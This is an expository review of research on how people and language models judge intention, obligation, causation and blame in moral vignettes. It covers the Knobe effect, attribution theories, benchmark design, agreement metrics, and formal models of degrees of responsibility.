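# How machines infer intentions, obligations and blame in ethical and legal vignettes, and how well they match people

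## What people work out about an agent before they assign blame

Moral psychologists study blame largely through vignettes, short written scenarios that usually vary in one or two details and are followed by fixed questions. Someone acts, something good or bad follows, and readers give a verdict, such as how much blame the agent deserves or whether the agent is guilty. Before reaching that verdict, they work out smaller facts, such as what the agent knew and meant to do. Computer scientists have built models to infer the same facts from the same stories, and an obvious test of such a model is to compare its answers with people's.

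Much of this work goes back to a story about a company chairman, which Knobe (2003) tested on 78 people in a Manhattan park in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment, only about making as much profit as he can, and tells him to start the programme. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Knobe randomly assigned people to read either this version or one in which "help" replaced "harm". In the harm version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the help version said he helped it intentionally.

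The environmental result is a side effect, something the chairman foresaw but did not aim at, and his stated attitude to it is the same in both texts. The asymmetry does not depend on the story being about companies or pollution. Knobe gave 42 more people a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill. The lieutenant cares only about taking the hill, but he knows that the move will bring the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. In this experiment, 77% called the bad side effect intentional, and 30% called the good one intentional. Across both experiments, readers gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

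Those samples were small, and park visitors do not represent the general population. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman experiment, slightly shortened and in German, with 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. The gap grew to about 83 percentage points, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and 7.5% the help. This was larger than in nearly all earlier studies. On a scale from 1 to 6, blame averaged 5.18 and praise 2.44. The gap in intentionality judgments was about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among natives, other things equal, and about 11 points wider among people in managerial jobs. These subgroup figures are tentative because they come from an exploratory analysis without correction for multiple tests. The average gap, though, is about as secure as any result in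 this literature, and it gives a clear target for models.

### The facts behind the verdict

For the chairman, readers have to work out the key factors that people rely on when they judge behaviour. Mao and Gratch (2012) call these factors attribution variables in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*.

In most accounts, people first work out whether the agent caused the harm. The chairman did, by approving the programme that damaged the environment. A cause need not involve a person. Shaver (1985) gives the examples of tornadoes and bacteria, which cause plenty of damage for which nobody is responsible. People then consider whether the agent knew the harm would follow and had control over it. The chairman knew because the vice-president had warned him, and he had control because he could have said no.

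Intention is harder because the word can mean either intending an act (act intention) or intending its result (outcome intention). The chairman meant to start the programme, but whether he also meant to harm the environment is a question about outcome intention. Mao and Gratch, following the psychologist Bernard Weiner, treat outcome intention as the one that matters most for responsibility. They give the example of riflemen who shoot at the enemy on purpose and expose their own position without intending to. The chairman story is awkward because his act intention is obvious, but readers judge his outcome intention differently depending on whether the outcome is good or bad.

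The vice-president's case adds two variables, obligation and coercion. An obligation is a duty to act or refrain from acting, and it can come from an order, a role, a social norm or a written rule. If the chairman orders the vice-president to carry out the programme, the order creates an obligation. On Mao and Gratch's account, it becomes coercion only if the vice-president is unwilling, because someone who wanted to run the programme anyway acts voluntarily. Coercion can move some or all of the responsibility from the person who acts to the person who applies the pressure. The chairman is under no such pressure, though he arguably has his own obligation not to damage the environment.

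Responsibility also differs from blame. Responsibility is the extent to which people attribute an outcome to an agent, while blame is the moral criticism the agent deserves for it after excuses and justifications are considered. Someone who shoots an attacker in self-defence is responsible for the death but may deserve no blame. Mantler, Schellenberg and Page (2003), in *Attributions for Serious Illness*, tested whether ordinary people separate these judgements. They had 222 students read about a man called William, who had AIDS or lung cancer, and rate his control over becoming ill, his responsibility for it and his blame. The students distinguished between the three, with average ratings of 14.7 for control, 12.8 for responsibility and 10.3 for blame on scales from 4 to 28.

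### Three theories of the route to blame

Psychologists have proposed theories of the order in which people settle these matters. The theories read almost like computer programs, which is partly why modellers adopted them.

Shaver's is the strictest. Shaver (1985), in *The Attribution of Causality*, begins by asking which antecedents involving human agency were sufficient for the event. If there are none, blame cannot follow. If there is a human cause, the perceiver goes on to the agent's foreknowledge, intention and freedom from coercion. Tomai and Forbus (2008), in *Using Qualitative Reasoning for the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, find four grades of responsibility in the theory, from lowest to highest:

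1. The agent caused the outcome without foreseeing it.
2. The agent foresaw it but did not intend it.
3. The agent intended it, but under coercion.
4. The agent intended it and nobody coerced them.

Shaver adds a check on whether the agent could understand that the outcome was wrong; a person without that capacity may bear some responsibility but is exempt from blame. The last step is to consider the agent's defences. In a justification, such as self-defence, the agent accepts responsibility but argues that blame should not follow. In an excuse, the agent denies one of the earlier steps ("I didn't know", "I didn't mean it"), which lowers the responsibility itself. The chairman's grade depends on his outcome intention. It is the second if he merely foresaw the harm and the fourth if he intended it.

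Weiner's theory uses much the same variables but, as Mao and Gratch describe it, does not presume that people consider them in a fixed sequence. Controllability is central to it. Shaver says little about how much it counts when an agent fails to foresee something they should have foreseen; for Weiner, that depends on whether the agent could have controlled the failure. Controllability also matters when nobody intends anything. People do not blame a person for obesity caused by an uncontrollable medical condition, but they may do so if a change of diet would have helped and the person never tried it. In *Judgments of Responsibility*, Weiner (1995) also sought to explain how a judgement of responsibility leads to anger and how both then affect helping and aggression.

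The Path Model, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) present in *A Theory of Blame*, is the most detailed of the three. They drop responsibility as a "hopelessly equivocal concept", since researchers have used the word to mean causation, obligation, intention and blame itself. They replace it with a branching procedure. The perceiver notices an event that violates a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If so, the perceiver asks whether the agent did so intentionally, and the answer determines what the perceiver asks next.

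When an act is intentional, people consider the agent's reasons. Good reasons, such as protecting oneself or serving a greater good, reduce blame, while selfish or vengeful ones increase it. When an event is unintentional, people instead consider whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so, meaning that the agent could both foresee the event and physically stop it. A driver who accidentally hits a pedestrian clearly had the obligation, so people will argue about capacity. In an earlier chart, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) set out these steps as numbered questions, most of which can be answered yes or no, and the chart would be easy to turn into code.

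The Path Model's two branches fit a pattern in the German data. Of the 1,152 people who read about the harm, 110 denied that the chairman had acted intentionally, but they still gave him an average of 3.70 for blame on the six-point scale, against 5.34 from those who thought he had. The model would predict this because he knew about the harm and could have stopped it, so the unintentional branch also leads to blame, though less of it. This is an interpretation, since Schmidt-Petri and colleagues did not ask their respondents about obligation or capacity. It does show why a matching blame score is weak evidence that two judges agree on intention.

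Malle and colleagues have some direct evidence for the order of the steps. In one set of experiments, participants read bare descriptions of bad events and could ask any questions before deciding who or what was to blame. They asked mostly about causes when they knew only the event, about intention once they knew an agent was involved, and about reasons once they knew the act was intentional. The pattern was less clear for unintentional acts, because people also asked about background details and about other people who might be involved. In another set, participants read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, rated blame, and then learned a new fact. They took longer to revise the rating when the fact contradicted their assumption about whether the act was intentional, for example by giving Eric's reason for doing it.

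The theorists' own laboratory ran the experiments. The order of the steps is only a default, and people skip steps when a story answers several questions at once. For example, "He forgot his wife's birthday" already implies that the act was unintentional and that he had an obligation. Malle and colleagues admit that the evidence on obligation is also thin, because most studies use stories in which the agent unquestionably had the duty and so cannot show what happens when the duty is in doubt.

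### Whether blame really comes last

In all three theories, people judge intention before they assign blame. Knobe's result suggests that blame may instead influence judgments of intention. He proposed that people are readier to blame for bad side effects than to praise for good ones, and that this may be why they readily call the bad ones intentional. Alicke's (2000) culpable control model is a more general theory of this sort, in which an early negative reaction creates a desire to blame and biases how people interpret the evidence. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, cite Alicke's experiment about a speeding driver who causes an accident. People attributed more recklessness or selfishness to the driver when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary gift.

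Malle and colleagues reply that someone hiding drugs may well drive faster and pay less attention, so readers could be drawing a sensible inference from his motive. In four further studies, they report, people lowered their blame after learning something mitigating as readily as they raised it after learning something aggravating, which someone bent on blaming would not do. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) also argues, from six studies, against the view that blameworthiness distorts judgements of intention. This evidence counts against crude theories that a wish to blame drives people's judgements. But people could revise blame even-handedly and still have let moral evaluation affect their first reading of the chairman's intention, and Schmidt-Petri and colleagues describe the debate about the cause of the Knobe effect as far from settled. Modellers have since offered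 formal explanations of the effect.

Even people's judgments of cause, supposedly the objective first step, depend on what the agent knows. In three experiments, *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* found that people rate an agent with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than an ignorant one who does exactly the same thing. They could also think of more ways the knowledgeable agent might have prevented the outcome. A program that computes cause first and never revises it will miss this effect.

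The wording of the final question matters too. Attribution theorists have typically held that a malicious intention is not enough for blame without a harmful consequence, but Cushman (2008) points to evidence that harmful intentions alone are enough for moral condemnation. Separating wrongness from blame resolves part of this disagreement. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary of the evidence, judgements of how wrong an act was depend mainly on what the agent believed and wanted, whereas blame and punishment also depend on the outcome, so a failed poisoning and a successful one can be judged equally wrong but punished differently.

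### What people judge, what they should judge and what the law requires

All of this describes what people do. Mao and Gratch distinguish such descriptive models from normative ones, which prescribe how people ought to assign responsibility and blame, and legal ones, which formalise how courts do so. A descriptive model is good if it agrees with everyday judgements, a normative model if it is consistent with principles such as fairness, and a legal model if it is consistent with past decisions.

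The same answer can therefore be right for one purpose and wrong for another. On Mao and Gratch's reading, Kant held that it would be rational to apply the same standards of responsibility to praiseworthy and blameworthy acts. By that standard the uneven blame and praise for the chairman looks like a mistake, but a good descriptive model should still reproduce it. Legally, many offences require a guilty mind, but under strict liability an agent can be liable without intention or knowledge, so the chairman's attitude to the environment would make no difference. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) mention a case in which police marksmen shot a barrister dead. The marksmen were found to have caused the death but not to be legally responsible for it, because they had acted in reasonable defence of themselves or others.

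Researchers have used three kinds of system to make these judgements. Hand-written rules turn a theory such as Shaver's into if-then statements. Mao and Gratch's rules were tested on variants of the chairman story. Causal and probabilistic models calculate how much an outcome depended on what an agent did, or which goals would make the agent's choice sensible. Language models, which are large neural networks trained on text, are given the vignette as written and answer the question directly.

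## Writing the vignettes and scoring a model against people

Knobe's chairman experiment has the basic design of a good vignette study. Its two versions differ by one word and each person reads only one version, so any difference between the two groups' answers comes from that word or from chance. Researchers can give a model the same stories, each in a fresh session so that one answer cannot influence the next, and see whether its answers shift as people's do.

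Larger vignette sets cross several factors. Suppose the chairman story varies in its outcome (harm or help), whether the vice-president warned the chairman, and whether the company's owners ordered him to go ahead. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 stories. Comparing the four with a warning to the four without one isolates the effect of foreknowledge, because the other factors balance out. Using every combination also reveals interactions, such as an order that reduces blame only when the chairman knew about the harm. But each new factor with two values doubles the number of stories.

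The questions need as much care as the stories. People separate responsibility from blame, so a single question about "fault" would blur the two. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a benchmark, treats them as separate targets.

A language model may also have seen published stories, along with the results, in training. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues instead generated new stories from templates in *INTUIT*. Experts wrote 24 templates without help from a language model. In each template, a few words can be switched while the rest of the plot and the four possible answers stay the same. In one story, for example, a character either puts a glass ornament down gently or drops it. A program then filled in names, places and objects at random to produce 5,760 stories. Random names make it harder for a model to recall a stored answer, though a familiar plot may still help it.

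The team also asked the models simple questions about comprehension and background knowledge, to distinguish failing to infer an intention from failing to follow the story. Each of the 147 human participants answered a subset in shuffled order, with the conditions balanced across groups. When a story required an inference about intentions, all four OpenAI models tested, the largest of which was GPT-4o, lost 10 to 28 percentage points more accuracy than people did. On stories about feelings, the models' accuracy improved relative to people's.

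### What each score measures

The simplest score is exact agreement, often called accuracy, which is the share of stories on which a model gives the same answer as people. It counts a close answer and a very different one as equally wrong, and it depends on how finely researchers divide the answers. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people and GPT-5 chose among four responses to a dilemma: the two original options, a compromise and a way of reframing the problem. On dilemmas about giving advice, GPT-5 scored only 0.38 for exact agreement. This is an F1 score, which balances missed answers against false ones, averaged over the four responses. But when people chose either a compromise or a reframing, GPT-5 also chose one of the two about 80% of the time.

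Exact agreement can also be high by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both judges gave each answer as often as they do now, but at random. Suppose people blame the agent in 90 of 100 stories and a model also blames the agent in 90, though not always the same ones. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the two agree on 82 stories, kappa is 0. If they agree on 92, kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56, so 92% accuracy is much less impressive here than it sounds. Basic kappa ignores how far apart two answers are, so it suits yes/no verdicts better than blame ratings.

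For ratings, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the model's ratings follow a straight line when plotted against people's, while Spearman's measures only whether both put the stories in the same order. Neither changes if the model's ratings are all too high or too close together. Mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's rating and people's, does pick this up. In this invented example, the two kinds of score come apart completely:

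| Story | People's mean | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Correlation with people | | 1 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Model A's ratings equal 2.7 plus 0.3 times people's, so both correlations are a perfect 1. Yet its ratings are off by one scale point on average, and it gives a 3 to an agent whom people barely blame. Model B has the same average error, but it gives every agent the same rating, so its ratings don't reflect any differences between the stories. A study therefore needs to report both correlation and average error. It also needs many stories, because a correlation over four points is very unstable. For this reason, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), on whistleblowing, relies on differences between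 conditions instead.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found that ChatGPT's moral ratings also correlate highly with people's but contain large errors. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared ratings from two models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. ChatGPT's ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. Unlike Model A, whose ratings span too narrow a range, ChatGPT tended to exaggerate, rating good and neutral actions as better than people did and bad ones as worse.

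Across the 60 situations, one ChatGPT model also used only nine distinct ratings and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 distinct values. Some of this difference is expected, because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere on a scale. But a model that uses only nine ratings has to give the same rating to many situations that people rate differently. Both models are now old, so the study is better evidence of the weakness of correlation as a measure of how well models match people than of how current systems perform.

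### Disagreement among people

Averages also hide how much people differ over a single story, so a model meant to represent a population needs to match the spread of answers as well as the average. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* uses human data on a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. Of the bilingual students who answered, 26.9% would push a man into its path, 34% would flip a switch and 39.2% would do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch, which matches about a third of the students. No single answer could match more than 39.2% of them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) similarly contrasts the range of human choices between transplant patients with models' tendency to concentrate on one answer.

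Disagreement also limits the other scores, because researchers only have a sample of people. If 25 people answer a yes/no question on which the population is evenly split, there is about a 23% chance that at least 16 will give the same answer. A model that correctly predicted the even split would then seem wrong. Researchers usually estimate this limit by splitting the participants at random and measuring how well one half's answers predict the other's.

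Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), the pooled choices of four models ranked the same kinds of moral violation first and last as most people did. This ranking was a product of the pooling and broke down in individual sets of vignettes.

### Comparing what moves people and models

A total score cannot show why a model disagrees with people. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore reused stories in which psychologists had already varied some factor. They transcribed 144 stories about causation from 20 papers and 62 moral dilemmas from another four, and collected 25 yes/no answers to each. In one causal story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break,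 although it took the weight of both children.

Two experts tagged the stories with the factors at work in them. For causation these were:

- whether one event was enough for the outcome or several were needed
- whether the agent knew what was going on
- whether the norm at issue was a rule or just what usually happens
- whether the event was normal or abnormal
- whether the agent acted or failed to act
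- when the event happened

The tags for the moral dilemmas covered whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, whether the agent used personal force, whether the agent also benefited, and whether the agent acted on the source of the danger or on its potential victims.

Nie and colleagues sorted each story into "yes" (more than 60% of people said yes), "no" (fewer than 40%) or "ambiguous", and did the same with the models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people most often, on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. These scores are low even for a three-way choice. Of the 62 moral stories, 29 were ambiguous by people's answers, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8% on them, higher than any model. The models' ranking also depended on the measure used. On the causal stories, a small model called Alpaca-7B had the lowest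 mean absolute error, 0.28 against GPT-4's 0.44, although it was close to chance at telling clear "yes" stories from clear "no" ones.

They then calculated how much each factor moved the answers, using a measure called the average marginal component effect:

effect of a factor = average "yes" rate in stories with the attribute − average "yes" rate in stories without it

People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause when it was abnormal. The effect was larger for text-davinci-003 and absent in the smaller models. People also tend to choose an event that breaks a rule as the cause over one that is merely unusual, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT tended to do the opposite. On the moral dilemmas, people were more accepting of a harmful action when the agent also saved themselves, whereas GPT-4 was more accepting when only others benefited. Of the models, only ChatGPT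 and GPT-4 matched people in being less accepting of personal force. No model clearly matched people in rating harm as more acceptable when it was a side effect than when it was a means, the distinction closest to outcome intention.

Misreading does not seem to explain GPT-4's disagreements with people. The team checked its explanations for 20 of the stories on which they disagreed, and it had the facts right in all of them. The effects of individual factors are less certain, because the calculation works best when the stories cover every combination of factor values. These stories came from different papers, so those with avoidable harm may differ from those with inevitable harm in other ways too. Agreement also depended on the prompt. Adding "James is a consequentialist" raised an older model's agreement on the moral dilemmas by about eight points, almost to GPT-4's level.

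Later studies have applied the same approach to more models and to stories with better controls. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on randomly generated dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, most of them on 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios. Many models had the same preferences as people, but much stronger ones. For GPT-4, the effects of sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. It also favoured pedestrians over passengers by 0.5, compared with 0.1 for people. Larger open-source models came closer to human preferences, but updates did not reliably bring a model closer.

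Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much added context shifts moral judgments. To dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, they added either an explicit statement of the good that breaking the rule would do, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship, for example by replacing hostages with "your family". Nearly all 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to stated benefits, while the 132 people in the comparison survey responded most to relationships (12 points) and least to stated benefits (8 points).

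Agreement with people on the original stories did not guarantee similar shifts in judgment when the stories changed. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with people on only 35% of the original stories, yet its shifts in response to vivid suffering had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50%, but its correlation for relationships was only 0.09. The human comparison used just 20 scenarios, so the individual correlations are rough. Even so, to find out whether a model uses an attribution variable as people do, a researcher has to change that variable and measure how the judgments shift.

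### When the wording changes

Models have had trouble both with small wording changes that alter a story's meaning and with those that don't. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 short descriptions of behaviour, changing as little as possible while altering the meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to 4, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

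Rewording the 30 items shifted the ratings of the 374 human participants by an average of 2.20 points. The four models' ratings shifted by between 0.42 (GPT-4o-mini) and 1.25 (Centaur, a model trained on people's answers in psychology experiments). The models' correlations with people were at least 0.97 for the original items, but only 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones. This is a good reason to distrust a near-perfect correlation on familiar stories. But some of the new items are bizarre, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and people often disagreed about them. The models were also much weaker than the best models of 2026, which may be much less likely to miss a changed letter.

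Frontier models still react to wording that should make no difference. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. This is a concern for the self-driving car results, which used the "Case" labels. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was phrased, whereas people did not.

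Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the sources of yes-no bias in ten frontier models by asking about the same decisions in "approve" and "oppose" versions and varying the order and labels of the answers. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, scored −0.91, of which −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna scored close to zero on the same test, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 towards whichever answer was affirmative. Reversing the question alone would not have revealed this. Letting models state their decision in free text, which a second model then classifies, avoids the problem and gave results close to those from rating scales.

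Emotional wording is harder to handle because it may be morally relevant. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding emotion to a scenario reversed up to 20% of models' yes/no judgements, while people's judgements did not shift systematically. People's judgements did shift in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, where the emotional passages described suffering that the agent could relieve.

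### Whether people are the right standard

Agreement with people is the right target for a model meant only to describe human judgement. The dispute is about whether it is also the right target for language models that give moral advice or make decisions themselves. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of such models and concluded that existing evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen stories.

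One objection to scoring models against people is that people's judgements are often poor. Cheung and colleagues found that people show an omission bias, a preference for inaction over action, and that models show a stronger one. If the bias is a mistake, a model without it would score lower for judging correctly. Nie and colleagues wrote "agreement" instead of "accuracy" because they did not want to imply that more agreement is better, and they suggested that we may want models to be less self-interested than people. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, went further, telling Scientific American that models' moral reasoning is "way better" than the average person's, which would make agreement with the average person too low a standard.

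*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* replies that many human biases are useful shortcuts that often work well. Anyone who wants to remove biases from a model has to decide which ones to keep, which is itself an ethical choice. Dropping agreement with people as the standard therefore does not provide a neutral one.

A model's score also depends on which people it is compared with. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of US adults and found that more capable models were further from the human average. The self-driving car study found the opposite trend among open-source models. The 2025 paper used a single human sample and warns against drawing strong conclusions about alignment from it.

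Experts are an alternative, but their answers need checking too. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers listed the criteria that a good analysis of each dilemma should meet, and leading models' answers scored poorly. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test was unfair because the models had not been asked to write such lists. When asked to, three frontier models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria, compared with 68% to 72% in their ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average.

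This is a strong argument against treating the philosophers' lists as an answer key, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. Much smaller models covered 81% to 86% of the points, almost as many as the frontier models, so listing relevant considerations may be easy, though weighing them is harder.

Others object that agreement on answers is not enough. Walter Quattrociocchi, in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, argues that models often match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". Part of his evidence is the justifications models gave when rating news sources. These do not settle the matter, because a written justification is a poor guide to how a model reached its answer, but they are a good reason to test the model's intermediate judgements as well as its verdict.

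The choice of standard matters more for some attribution variables than for others. The text establishes whether the chairman knew about the harm, so a model that gets this wrong has misread the story, whatever people say. But a model's answer about whether he harmed the environment intentionally can only be scored against people's responses or against theories that philosophers and psychologists still dispute.

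## Working out how much each agent caused

Cause has the most developed mathematics of the attribution variables. The simplest test, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, is whether the outcome would have happened without the agent. The chairman is clearly a cause by this test, but it fails when several people contribute to the same result.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives two cases where the but-for test fails. In the first, a candidate wins an election by eleven votes to none. Changing any one vote would have made no difference, so the test implies that none of his voters caused the victory. In the second, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. The test therefore implies that her throw did not cause the bottle to shatter, which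 is plainly wrong.

### Structural causal models

Chockler and Halpern handle both cases with structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables with equations that fix the value of each one from the values of others, apart from some background variables whose values come from outside. In the bottle story every variable is either true or false, and an arrow runs from each variable to whatever depends on it:

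- Suzy throws → Suzy's rock hits → the bottle shatters
- Billy throws → Billy's rock hits → the bottle shatters
- Suzy's rock hits → Billy's rock does not hit

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. To work out a counterfactual, a program sets one variable directly and recalculates every variable that depends on it. If it sets "Suzy throws" to false, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters.

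Halpern had already worked out a less strict definition of cause with Judea Pearl. An event can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some other facts have changed. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because the outcome depends on it once Billy doesn't throw. A further condition rules out Billy's throw. The outcome would have depended on his throw if Suzy hadn't thrown, but his rock never actually hit the bottle. When that fact is held fixed, his throw no longer breaks the bottle. The condition only works if the model contains the right variables. Without the two "rock hits" variables, the model can't distinguish Billy's throw from Suzy's, and both count as causes.

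### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern then turn this yes/no definition into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. Someone who is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of his voters could have reversed the result, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. These degrees are not shares of a fixed total, since the six winning voters in the close election have 1 each.

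Responsibility in this sense depends on the facts, whatever the agent knew. For blame, Chockler and Halpern use what the agent believed before acting. They list the situations the agent considered possible, calculate the degree of responsibility in each, and average them:

degree of blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds a live round, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each believed there was a one in ten chance that his was the live round, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. A marksman who was certain that he had a blank would have no blame, even if he fired the fatal shot. Other researchers have since tested the definitions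 on people, using firing-squad stories.

The formula leaves open whose beliefs to use. A doctor who kills a patient with a drug, unaware of its dangerous side effect, gets a blame of 0. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known, and the same formula gives a high number with the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature. It can also use what people know afterwards. In another example, spraying insecticide raises the neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a neighbour then catches one. Of every 30 people with colds near a sprayed field, 20 would have caught one anyway, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3. If a cold costs $300, that suggests damages of $100.

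Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, so their formula cannot distinguish between some of the stories that psychologists use. The chairman gets the same score for harming the environment as for helping it, because the causal structure and his knowledge are the same in both versions. The formula therefore cannot reproduce the Knobe effect. A vice-president who carries out the programme under threat of dismissal also gets the same score as one who does it gladly. Later models add intentions and alternatives to the causal calculation.

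The score also depends on modelling choices that the story does not determine. If a modeller represents the other ten voters in the 11–0 election as one variable instead of ten, the remaining voter's responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2, because changing all ten votes now counts as a single change. The formula also ignores the size of each contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear only 999, and another dumps 100, the porch collapses and the two get equal scores.

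Courts do not always divide damages by degree of responsibility. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have been enough to break it. Suzy and Billy each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but under American tort law the owner may still be able to recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

### Comparing the agent with a replacement

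The but-for test changes what the agent did and keeps the agent. Courts also use a "reasonable person" test, which keeps the situation and changes the agent. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2014), in *Wins above replacement*, built a model on this second idea. An observer starts with expectations about how well a person in that position will do, watches what the agent does, and updates them:

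responsibility = expected future results after seeing the action − expected future results before

A positive number means credit and a negative one means blame. The model includes three kinds of agent. A reasonable agent usually picks the option that looks better, an unreasonable one usually picks the option that looks worse, and a skilled one can tell what will actually happen.

The team tested the model on 83 people with two versions of the same problem. In one, a goalkeeper knows that a striker shoots to one side 80% of the time, and must choose which way to jump. In the other, a game-show contestant must predict where a two-coloured spinner will land, with the same odds. People blamed failure more when the choice had been unlikely to succeed, whichever version they read. Goalkeepers got more credit for saving an unlikely shot than an expected one, but contestants got less credit for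 correctly guessing the unlikely colour than the likely one.

The model explains this by how plausible skill is in each scenario. With the team's settings, a save on the 20% side raises the probability that the goalkeeper is skilled from 0.45 to about 0.89. A correct guess on the 20% colour raises the probability that the contestant is skilled from 0.25 to about 0.5, but it raises the probability that the contestant is unreasonable by just as much. The explanation is plausible, but the team chose those starting probabilities to fit the ratings, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the model can fit the reversal than that it predicted it. The rise in blame for long shots is better evidence for the model because it follows whatever the starting probabilities are.

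Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, turned the idea into a simpler question about replacement. A village needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. One of each agrees to help, and the ship gets built. If the carpenter had said no, the village would have asked the other carpenters one by one, and the ship would have failed only if all of them had said no too. If carpenter i would have said yes with probability pᵢ, then:

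replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If three busy carpenters would each agree 25% of the time, the original carpenter's replaceability is 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58, and it rises to 0.98 if each would agree 75% of the time. The higher the replaceability, the less responsible the original carpenter is for the ship.

In the first experiment, 50 people rated helpers who had between zero and three possible replacements. Ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at r = 0.99. This correlation is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Chockler and Halpern's formula and a simple rule based only on the number of replacements would both predict the same kind of decline.

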